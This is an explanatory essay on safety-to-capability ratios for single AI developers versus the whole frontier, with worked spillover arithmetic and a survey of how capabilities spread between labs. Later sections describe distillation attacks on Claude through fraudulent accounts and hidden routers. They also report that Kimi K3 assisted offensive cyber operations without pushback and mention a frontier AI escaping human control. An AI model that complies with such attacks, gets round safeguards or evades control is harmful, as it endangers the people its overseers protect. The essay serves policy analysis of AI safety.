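# Whose safety-to-capability ratio matters: one AI developer's or the whole frontier's

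## What is a safety-to-capability ratio, and why ask whose it is?

A safety-to-capability ratio compares how much safety an AI developer, or a group of developers, has achieved with how capable its systems are. Capability here means general competence, including accuracy on ordinary tasks, reasoning and planning. Safety covers whatever keeps that competence from causing severe harm, such as training a model to refuse help with a weapon or monitoring it for misbehaviour. Researchers compare the two because neither is very informative alone. A more capable model makes fewer blunders but can also do more damage, and a safeguard that was sufficient for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. The ratio also depends on whose systems are counted, because the same advance can raise one developer's ratio and lower another's.

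Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, builds safeguards meant to stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and it also keeps making Claude more capable. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They did this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Together, they targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic judged models built this way "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

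Suppose capability and safety are each scored in points. A careful developer raises its capability from 100 to 120 and its safety from 40 to 60, so its ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A rival with a capability of 80 and a safety of 20 copies the 20-point capability gain but does nothing about safety, so its ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The careful developer can truthfully report an improvement even though tests of the rival's model would show a decline.

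It is uncertain how closely the real case fits this pattern. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips, and the evidence in its announcement concerns account traffic, not the behaviour of the resulting models. Some outside evidence also fits it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive cyber operations without pushback. It is a separate question whether K3 owes any of its skill to Claude. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale to build K3. Moonshot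 had not responded.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes distillation as a legal and widespread practice that cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also suggests that new countermeasures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The puzzle remains, though, because a rival's ratio falls whenever its capability grows by a larger percentage than its safety, and even a partial copy can cause that.

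### Differential technological development

The idea behind the ratio is older than any of these companies. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably build it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it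 meant having defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

Bostrom's essay already raised the question of whose progress counts. He remarked in a parenthesis that how much "we" can affect depends on how one defines "we", and then graded advances partly by who makes them. He argued that progress that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it, in which case it is an advantage because it increases their superiority over potential enemies. Yet earlier in the essay he had considered every country's progress, doubting that a majority of countries would gain any safety by outlawing a destructive nanotechnology if less scrupulous ones forged ahead.

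Present-day readers may also be surprised that Bostrom put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help against other threats.

Two decades later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked the idea up for people who fund and regulate research. Their model is climate policy, where the early advance of low-emission technologies reduces the harm from the technologies they replace. They recommend looking across a whole portfolio of technologies for a given risk, delaying or halting those that increase it, and advancing three sorts that reduce it:

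- defensive technologies, as a vaccine is against a pathogen;
- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous;
- substitutes, which deliver a similar benefit at less risk.

This works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, a claim that is probably appropriately modest. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al.'s *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), presents the same idea under a different name.

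The intended readers range from government funders and regulators to philanthropists and companies, and their portfolios differ enormously. A government can weigh technologies across a whole economy, while a company mostly controls the timing of its own products. If the company holds back a dangerous product, a competitor may still release a similar one.

### Capabilities externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied differential development to individual research projects. They wrote for machine-learning researchers who want their work to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), and they worried that these researchers could mislead themselves. A researcher might build a model that scores better on a chosen measure of safety and conclude that the world is safer, but the model may score better simply because it is more capable overall.

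Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on the safety measure but is otherwise no more capable. Model C does better than A on both safety and general capability. Greater capability can help or harm, so model C's overall effect is unclear, while model B is more clearly an improvement. They call the extra capability in model C a *capabilities externality*, meaning a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of pursuing safety.

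Hendrycks and Mazeika give work on user preferences as one example. Some researchers consider teaching a model what its users want a safety goal, and developers pursue it by training language models on people's judgements of summaries, answers and computer code. But users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them can amount to making it more intelligent, even when the researchers describe the result as learning "human values". Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting values instead, such as the intrinsic goods of knowledge and friendship, which should increase capabilities less.

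The paper's other example is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by being right more often (accuracy), by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration), or by reporting what it believes (honesty). Greater accuracy is greater capability, so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety would do better to work on calibration and honesty.

Improving a model's capabilities can also improve its safety. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the accuracy of image classifiers against their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything they were trained on. The more accurate classifiers tend to be better at it without any special effort. A new method that only moves a classifier further along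 this trend line adds no safety beyond what ordinary progress would have delivered. On this view, a method counts as safety research only if it makes a classifier better at anomaly detection than its accuracy would predict.

They advise researchers to test how much a method advances its safety goal and how it affects rough indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images or scores in Atari games. They say the aim should be to improve the balance between the two or, "so to speak", a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they give no formula. If we read the ratio literally as safety S divided by capability C, it rises exactly when S grows by a larger percentage than C. The careful developer's ratio in the invented example therefore rises, because safety grows by 50% and capability by 20%.

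It would fail the stricter advice that Hendrycks and Mazeika give to more cautious researchers, which is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A ratio can keep improving while capability rises, and they think capability has mixed effects on safety. The case for work that leaves capability unchanged is much simpler. They don't consider capability bad in itself, and they expect humanity to need it eventually, but they advise cautious researchers to leave it to others. Some colleagues say that studying long-term safety problems requires more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will supply the capability anyway.

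### The project, the developer and the world

That answer depends on what everyone else is doing, whereas the measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend concern one method. They write of improving "our overall safety", where "our" seems to mean everybody's. But in their questionnaire for checking a paper's effect on x-risk, they ask how "this" improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and "this" is the paper being checked. They never say whose safety and whose capability belong in the ratio. A researcher choosing between two methods can safely ignore the omission, but it matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to release a model.

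One of the sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in as examples covers adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs altered to deceive it. They say the method directly improves the safety-capabilities balance because it raises robustness while somewhat reducing ordinary accuracy. But they also acknowledge that most real-world image classification does not use it, because it lowers accuracy, slows training and is hard to implement. The project's ratio is excellent, but the world's has hardly moved, because a safety method protects only the systems whose developers adopt it.

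The other sheet covers *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text-based adventure games with actions marked as moral or immoral to test how AI agents behave. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a software library to sample text from a language model more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to general capabilities research. The contribution is tiny, but it does not show up in the agents' moral behaviour or in any game score. Other researchers could use the faster code for any purpose.

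The developer is a level between the project and the world. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss an objection that applies here, that safety work may create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy their models earlier. They accept this as something to guard against. A safety team could satisfy every question on the sheet while its employer, reassured by the team's results, released a stronger model sooner than it otherwise would have. The developer's own balance might then get worse even though the project looked good.

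The *local ratio* is one developer's safety divided by its capability. The *global ratio* is the safety-to-capability ratio across all developers whose systems could cause severe harm. It needs a stated rule for combining developers, because adding up everyone's points and looking only at the least safe developer can lead to opposite conclusions. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the developers who build them.

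A system can fall short of the frontier and still be dangerous enough to belong in the global ratio. In the July 2026 tests, The Decoder reported, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Yet K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of its ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, which made the attack easier, but the UK institute concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

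Developers judging their own work tend to reason from the local ratio, or from a single project. Critics and governments more often start from total risk. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, charts K3 alongside other models on a single scale. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighed the benefit of delaying superintelligence by a year against every other existential threat humanity would face during the delay. He guessed that the delay would reduce AI risk by about one percentage point.

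## How do several developers' ratios combine into one?

The simplest way to combine several developers' ratios is to divide the developers' total safety by their total capability. This *pooled ratio* treats the whole industry as one large developer. That assumption fails for some kinds of harm, but it makes it easy to follow what happens when one developer's gains reach another.

Suppose only two developers have systems that could cause severe harm. Developer A has 60 points of safety and 100 of capability, so its local ratio is 0.60. Developer B has 20 points of safety and 80 of capability, so its local ratio is 0.25. Together they have 80 points of safety and 180 of capability, so the pooled ratio is 0.444.

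A then releases a model that adds 6 points to its safety and 8 to its capability. Its own ratio rises to 0.611 (66/108). What happens to the pooled ratio depends on B:

- If nothing spreads to B, the pooled ratio rises to 0.457 (86/188).
- If B copies all 8 points of capability and none of the safety, it falls to 0.439 (86/196).
- If B copies the capability and also adopts 3 of the 6 points of safety, it rises to 0.454 (89/196).

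A built the same model in all three cases. The pooled ratio also depends on when it is calculated. On the day of the release it is 0.457, because B has had no time to copy anything. A month or a year later, it might be 0.439.

### The spillover condition

A batch of new safety and new capability raises the pooled ratio only if the batch has a higher ratio than the pool it joins, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if the mark is above that average. The batch contains A's gains plus any gains its rivals pick up.

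The *capability spillover*, p, is the share of A's capability gain that reaches a rival. The *safety spillover*, q, is the share of A's safety gain that a rival puts into practice. Say that A gains s points of safety and c points of capability, and that each of its n rivals picks up the same shares. The industry's safety then grows by s at A and by qs at each rival, or s(1 + nq) in all. By the same reasoning, its capability grows by c(1 + np). If the industry started with total safety S and total capability C, the new pooled ratio is:

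(S + s(1 + nq)) / (C + c(1 + np))

To find out when this exceeds the old ratio, S/C, multiply both sides by both denominators. The product SC appears on each side and cancels, so the pooled ratio rises exactly when:

(s(1 + nq)) / (c(1 + np)) > S/C

A's local test is simpler. Its own ratio rises when s/c is higher than its current ratio. In the example, s/c is 6/8, or 0.75, which is above A's current 0.60. The pooled test multiplies s/c by (1 + nq)/(1 + np) and compares the result with the industry's ratio instead of A's. If rivals adopt safety as readily as they copy capability, p equals q and the multiplier is 1. If they copy capability more readily, the multiplier is below 1 and A needs a higher s/c to pass.

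If A has one rival, B, and B adopts none of A's safety gain, the pooled ratio falls once B copies more than 69% of A's capability gain, or 5.5 of the 8 points. If B copies the whole capability gain, it has to adopt about 19% of the safety gain, just over one point, to keep the pooled ratio from falling. That requirement is fairly low, but it depends on A's gain being a good one.

When A has more rivals, less copying by each can lower the pooled ratio. Suppose A faces four developers like B. The pooled ratio then starts at 0.333. If none of the four adopts any safety, it falls once each copies more than 31% of A's capability gain. With a very large number of such rivals, A's own model hardly affects the totals, and the pooled ratio rises only if rivals adopt safety at more than a third of the rate at which they copy capability (q/p > 1/3).

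The formula's p and q may well move together, even though they look independent. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety measures also advance capability, and that others need advanced capability to work. A developer that shares such a measure raises both p and q. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues also distinguish the knowledge that safety research produces, which others can often use freely, from the computing power, money and specialists that safety work requires, which are scarce. A rival might therefore read everything A publishes about a safeguard and still have a q near zero because it won't pay to run it.

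### When the developer gets worse and the pool gets better

A's ratio can also fall while the pooled ratio rises. Suppose A's new model adds only 4 points of safety along with the 8 of capability, and nothing spreads. A's ratio falls to 0.593 (64/108), but the pooled ratio rises to 0.447 (84/188), because the ratio of the added points is 0.50, which is lower than A's previous ratio but higher than the industry's.

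A developer that is safer than average can thus lower its standards slightly and still raise the average. Relying on this would be unwise because the margin is tiny. If B copied just one of the 8 capability points, that would cancel the whole improvement in the pooled ratio.

A developer with a below-average ratio has the opposite problem, because it can raise its own ratio while lowering the pooled one. If B gains 3 points of safety and 8 of capability while A stays the same, B's ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.261, but the pooled ratio falls to 0.441. This happens even without any spillover, because B has added less safety per point of capability than the industry had before.

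### When every developer improves and the pool gets worse

Now suppose both developers improve at once, B much faster than A. A reaches 66 points of safety and 105 of capability, a ratio of 0.629. B reaches 52 points of safety and 200 of capability, and its ratio rises slightly to 0.26. Both ratios have risen, but the pooled ratio has fallen from 0.444 to 0.387 (118/305).

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. This can happen if a larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups with the highest death rates.

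The same thing happens with A and B because the pooled ratio is an average of their ratios, weighted by each developer's share of total capability. A's share falls from 56% to 34%, so B's low ratio gets much more weight. If the shares had stayed the same, the two improvements would have raised the pooled ratio to about 0.465.

The reversal cannot happen if all developers' capabilities grow by the same percentage. The weights then stay the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a total cannot reverse the pattern of its groups in that case. The reversal also cannot happen if the worst developer's ratio today is higher than the best developer's was last year, because the pooled ratio always lies between the lowest and highest individual ratios. That condition isn't met here, since B's new ratio of 0.26 is far below A's old ratio of 0.60.

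The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which such reversals appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That low rate offers little reassurance about AI developers, because they do not grow at random. A developer that is catching up is growing faster than the leader, and if it is also less careful, the weights will shift towards the lower ratio each year.

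The pooled ratio fell even though neither developer's ratio did. The fall reflects a real change: B grew from the smaller developer to one with nearly twice A's capability, and its ratio is less than half of A's. An unweighted average of the two ratios would have hidden this change, rising from 0.425 to 0.444. Whether the fall in the pooled ratio should count against the industry depends on how the harm comes about.

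### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The pooled ratio lets A's safety make up for B's lack of it, even though A's safeguards do nothing to stop someone using B's model. The ratio would still be 0.444 if A had all 80 points of safety and B had none. If A instead doubled in size, to 120 points of safety and 200 of capability, the ratio would rise to 0.50, although B's systems would be as dangerous as before.

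Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as clean air, which everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. People are tempted to free-ride by letting others pay for these goods. Blomquist and colleagues think AI safety is prone to this because a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but shares the benefits with everyone. How bad the free-riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine.

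Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, takes three rules for combining separate efforts from a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer and illustrates them with the defence of a city. Under summation, or "total effort", all the builders work on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall's height varies, and attackers come over at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

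In Varian's simplest model of summation, the person with the most to gain from safety relative to its cost does all the work. A pooled ratio could therefore look respectable even if one developer were doing nearly all the safety work. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody has a reason to do more than the person who does the least, so the person with the least to gain sets the level for everyone. This makes people less likely to free-ride, since anyone who slacks off lowers their own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with people who contributed in turn and found, as predicted, that free-riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

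That finding is only mildly encouraging for AI. It helps if every developer badly wants to avoid the harm, but one that doesn't care much will still set the level for the rest. Varian shows that when people's costs vary, adding more people makes a summation system more reliable, because a newcomer might be the best contributor so far, and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer might be the worst.

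The best-shot rule describes the discovery of safety techniques better than their use. The research group AI Impacts (2016) sorted the problems of safe superintelligence using a related scheme by the economist Scott Barrett. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system as a "single best effort", like deflecting an asteroid, because one country's solution could serve the whole world. It classed the problem of stopping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as "mutual restraint", like not using nuclear weapons.

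AI Impacts had governments in mind, not companies, and it applied the asteroid comparison only to the technical problem in isolation. This limit matters because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, whereas each developer still has to adopt a method for controlling AI. The case of adversarial training shows that many may not.

### Which rule fits which harm

**Misuse of the least guarded system.** A person who wants help with a cyberattack can try several systems, so the weakest-link rule fits best. It uses the lowest ratio among the systems capable enough for the job. In the example, that is B's 0.25, which A's new model leaves unchanged if B copies nothing from it. The ratio falls to 0.227 if B copies the capability alone and rises to 0.261 if B also adopts 3 points of safety.

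*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, makes the same point about a real company: even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous capabilities. But a very weak model with no safeguards isn't the weakest link, because it isn't capable enough to do the damage. Kimi K3 is good enough at hacking to count.

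If the danger is that the most capable system escapes human control, the ratio that matters is the leading developer's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known race model in which the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. In the Simpson's paradox example, A's ratio of 0.60 is the relevant one while A leads, and B's poor record is irrelevant. When B overtakes A, the ratio at the frontier falls abruptly from 0.60 to 0.26, a much steeper drop than in the pooled ratio.

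Developers' risks may also add up, with each contributing its own separate chance of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a single risk that all AI companies face and that each company's research increases. This doesn't quite justify using the pooled ratio, because the total depends on the risk that remains at each developer rather than the safety each has achieved. Suppose A's systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and B's have an independent 3% chance, for a total of just under 4%. If A eliminates its share, 3% remains, and no amount of extra safety at A can reduce it further.

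The pooled ratio fits best when developers' safety work contributes to a shared defense, for example if several of them fund the same team to detect and respond to attacks.

A more cautious rule divides the lowest safety level among developers (a weakest-link measure) by the highest capability level (a best-shot measure). This ratio starts at 20/100, or 0.20, and falls to 20/108, or 0.185, after A's gain if nothing spreads. The same gain improved both A's ratio and the pooled ratio, but it worsens this one because A's 6 points of safety don't count until B has them too. No actual system combines B's safety with A's capability, so the figure doesn't describe a present danger. It makes sense as a warning if A's capabilities are likely to reach B soon through copying, theft or B's own research.

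The example looks quite different from one rule to the next:

| Rule | Start | A's gain stays private | B copies 8 capability | B also adopts 3 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable developer's ratio (A) | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Lowest ratio (B) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Pooled ratio | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Lowest safety / highest capability | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.213 |

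Developer A and a critic could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether A's model had made the world safer, because they would be worried about different catastrophes.

### When the gap is a better guide than the ratio

Subtracting safety from capability can give a different answer from dividing safety by capability. A's gap starts at 40 points (100 minus 60) and widens to 42 after A gains 6 points of safety and 8 of capability, even though its ratio improves. The gap narrows only if safety gains more points than capability, but a ratio below 1 can improve even when safety gains fewer.

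The total gap across both developers starts at 100. It grows to 102 if A's gain stays private, to 110 if B copies the capability, and to 107 if B also adopts 3 points of safety. The gap widens even in the two cases where the pooled ratio rises.

If people make 100 harmful requests of a system and its safeguards stop 60, the ratio is 0.60 and the gap is the 40 that get through. If a later system attracts 1,000 such requests and stops 600, the ratio is still 0.60, but the gap grows to 400. The ratio measures how likely the safeguards are to stop any one attempt, but if each successful attempt does similar damage, the gap is the more important measure because total harm depends on how many succeed.

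This matters most when even one catastrophe would be intolerable. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that some level of reliability is good enough for most risks, but that people can't tolerate even one existential catastrophe. They measure reliability in "nines", where a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99% is two. If the number of dangerous occasions grows tenfold, a developer needs one more nine to keep the expected number of failures the same.

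The gap is also a better guide than the ratio when harm begins at a threshold. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that face no risk of disaster until the more capable one passes the level that current safety can handle. The risk then depends on how far capability exceeds that level. Improving the ratio before that point doesn't reduce the risk, because it is already zero.

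Contests with an attacker can work this way too. In Varian's version, the chance that a system fails depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender gets more benefit than the attacker for the money it spends, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, the defender has to make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. Doubling both sides' efforts doubles the difference between them but doesn't change their ratio.

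A widening gap isn't always a reason to slow down, however. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which larger economies run a greater risk of existential catastrophe each year, all else being equal. Faster growth can still reduce the total risk in this model, because a society that gets rich sooner also starts spending heavily on safety sooner, and so faces the higher annual risk for fewer years. This effect can't be seen from the gap or ratio in a single year.

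The gap is also hard to use in practice, because it makes sense only if one point of safety offsets one point of capability, and no agreed scale works like that. The ratio doesn't need matching units, since measuring capability in different units changes every developer's ratio by the same factor and leaves their order intact. But it does need a meaningful zero. If the capability scale started 100 points lower, A would begin with 200 points instead of 100, and gaining 4 points of safety and 8 of capability would raise its ratio from 0.300 to 0.308 instead of lowering it. The gap is easiest to defend when somebody has already specified how much protection a given capability requires. For instance, if a model that can help design a biological weapon must have certain safeguards before release, the gap is the list of safeguards it still lacks.

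## How do one developer's capability gains reach its rivals?

In the examples so far, developer B copied some share of A's capability gain. B might do this by reading A's papers, downloading a model that A has released, hiring A's staff, training on A's outputs, stealing A's model or just hearing that A's approach works. What B gets ranges from a finished system to a hint, and B needs anywhere from hours to more than a year to use it.

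### The channels

Rivals who learn a method from a paper still have to get it working themselves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders also read their followers' papers, so publishing doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

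When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), rivals get the finished model and can run it within hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Open releases mostly help rivals that are behind the best open-weight model, because the leading companies keep their strongest models closed.

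Staff who change employers take know-how with them, including what their old team tried without success. Epoch AI mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a company with much less computing power, but people move in the other direction too. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays roughly $100,000 to $200,000, so the richer companies can often outbid the others. It is hard to tell how fast know-how spreads this way, because there is little public record of what people pass on when they talk or change jobs.

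Distillation transfers a model's behaviour on whatever tasks the rival asks about. It can begin the day a model goes on sale, and it needs relatively little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The amount of computing power saved varies widely between tests. Models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less computing power for pretraining to reach a given score on a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a set of mathematics problems.

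A small model can learn only so much from a larger one, though. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller, but not eliminate it.

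A rival that stole a model's weights would get all of the model's capabilities at once, even if the developer had decided not to sell it. The rival would also get any refusals trained into the model, but not the monitoring that runs on the developer's servers. American companies often call distillation theft, but their accusations in 2026 are about rivals collecting model outputs, not stealing weights.

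The knowledge that something is possible spreads fastest. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched. A rival that has seen a result no longer has to worry that the approach is a dead end and can put many more people and chips on the problem, though it still has to work out how to do it.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship.

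OpenAI published o1's results and sold access to the model, but kept the weights and the detailed training recipe to itself. Other developers therefore knew that a reasoning model was possible and roughly how good one could be. Epoch AI reports that several followed within months, some using several times less training compute. We would expect them to follow this quickly if the announcement itself gave them much of what they needed.

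The popular belief that R1 cost a fraction of what o1 did rests partly on a guess about how much compute o1 took to train. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and o1 about ten times as many. It calls the o1 figure speculative because the figure depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that the additional training used relatively little compute.

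Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs is also unsettled. In 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). A year later, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was free-riding on American companies' capabilities. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the allegations by late February 2026.

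DeepSeek clearly did some of the work itself. Epoch AI credits it with GRPO, the algorithm it used to train R1 through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and that distillation alone is not enough. So even if OpenAI's suspicion is correct, copied outputs are unlikely to explain all of R1. The case is good evidence that reasoning models spread quickly, but much weaker evidence about which channel mattered most.

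Matching a score is also easier than matching a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with newer open models, such as Kimi K3, that can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and allowed for uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores.

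The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the score it is catching up to. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions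 may perform worse.

The lag has been shrinking on cyber tasks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the longer simulations less weight because it has fewer of them.

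AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. That seems right, since the Epoch AI lag widened slightly while the cyber lag narrowed. On a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months. On another composite index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

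AISI also cautions that the old pattern may not hold for the big jump in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July provides partial evidence on this. The Decoder reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On the browser vulnerabilities, the American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none.

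In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. K3's scores hardly refute Amodei's estimate, because those benchmarks did not test dangerous cyber skills.

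Measures of how far open-weight models lag also leave out rivals that keep their models closed, whose capabilities can be much closer to one another. In the Epoch AI data, Google's best model from February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from April all score between 156.1 and 156.7, while the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points. If an American developer is worried about how its next release will affect the frontier, its closest followers may be other American companies with closed models.

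### The distillation accusations of 2026

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's February letter to the House committee as alleging that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying a model's written reasoning. According to the letter, they now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning of that data and further training on preferred answers, and they reached OpenAI's models through third-party "routers" that hid who was asking. The article also notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

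In an announcement later that month, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against criteria. A developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so its model gains from Claude's judgement as well as Claude's answers.

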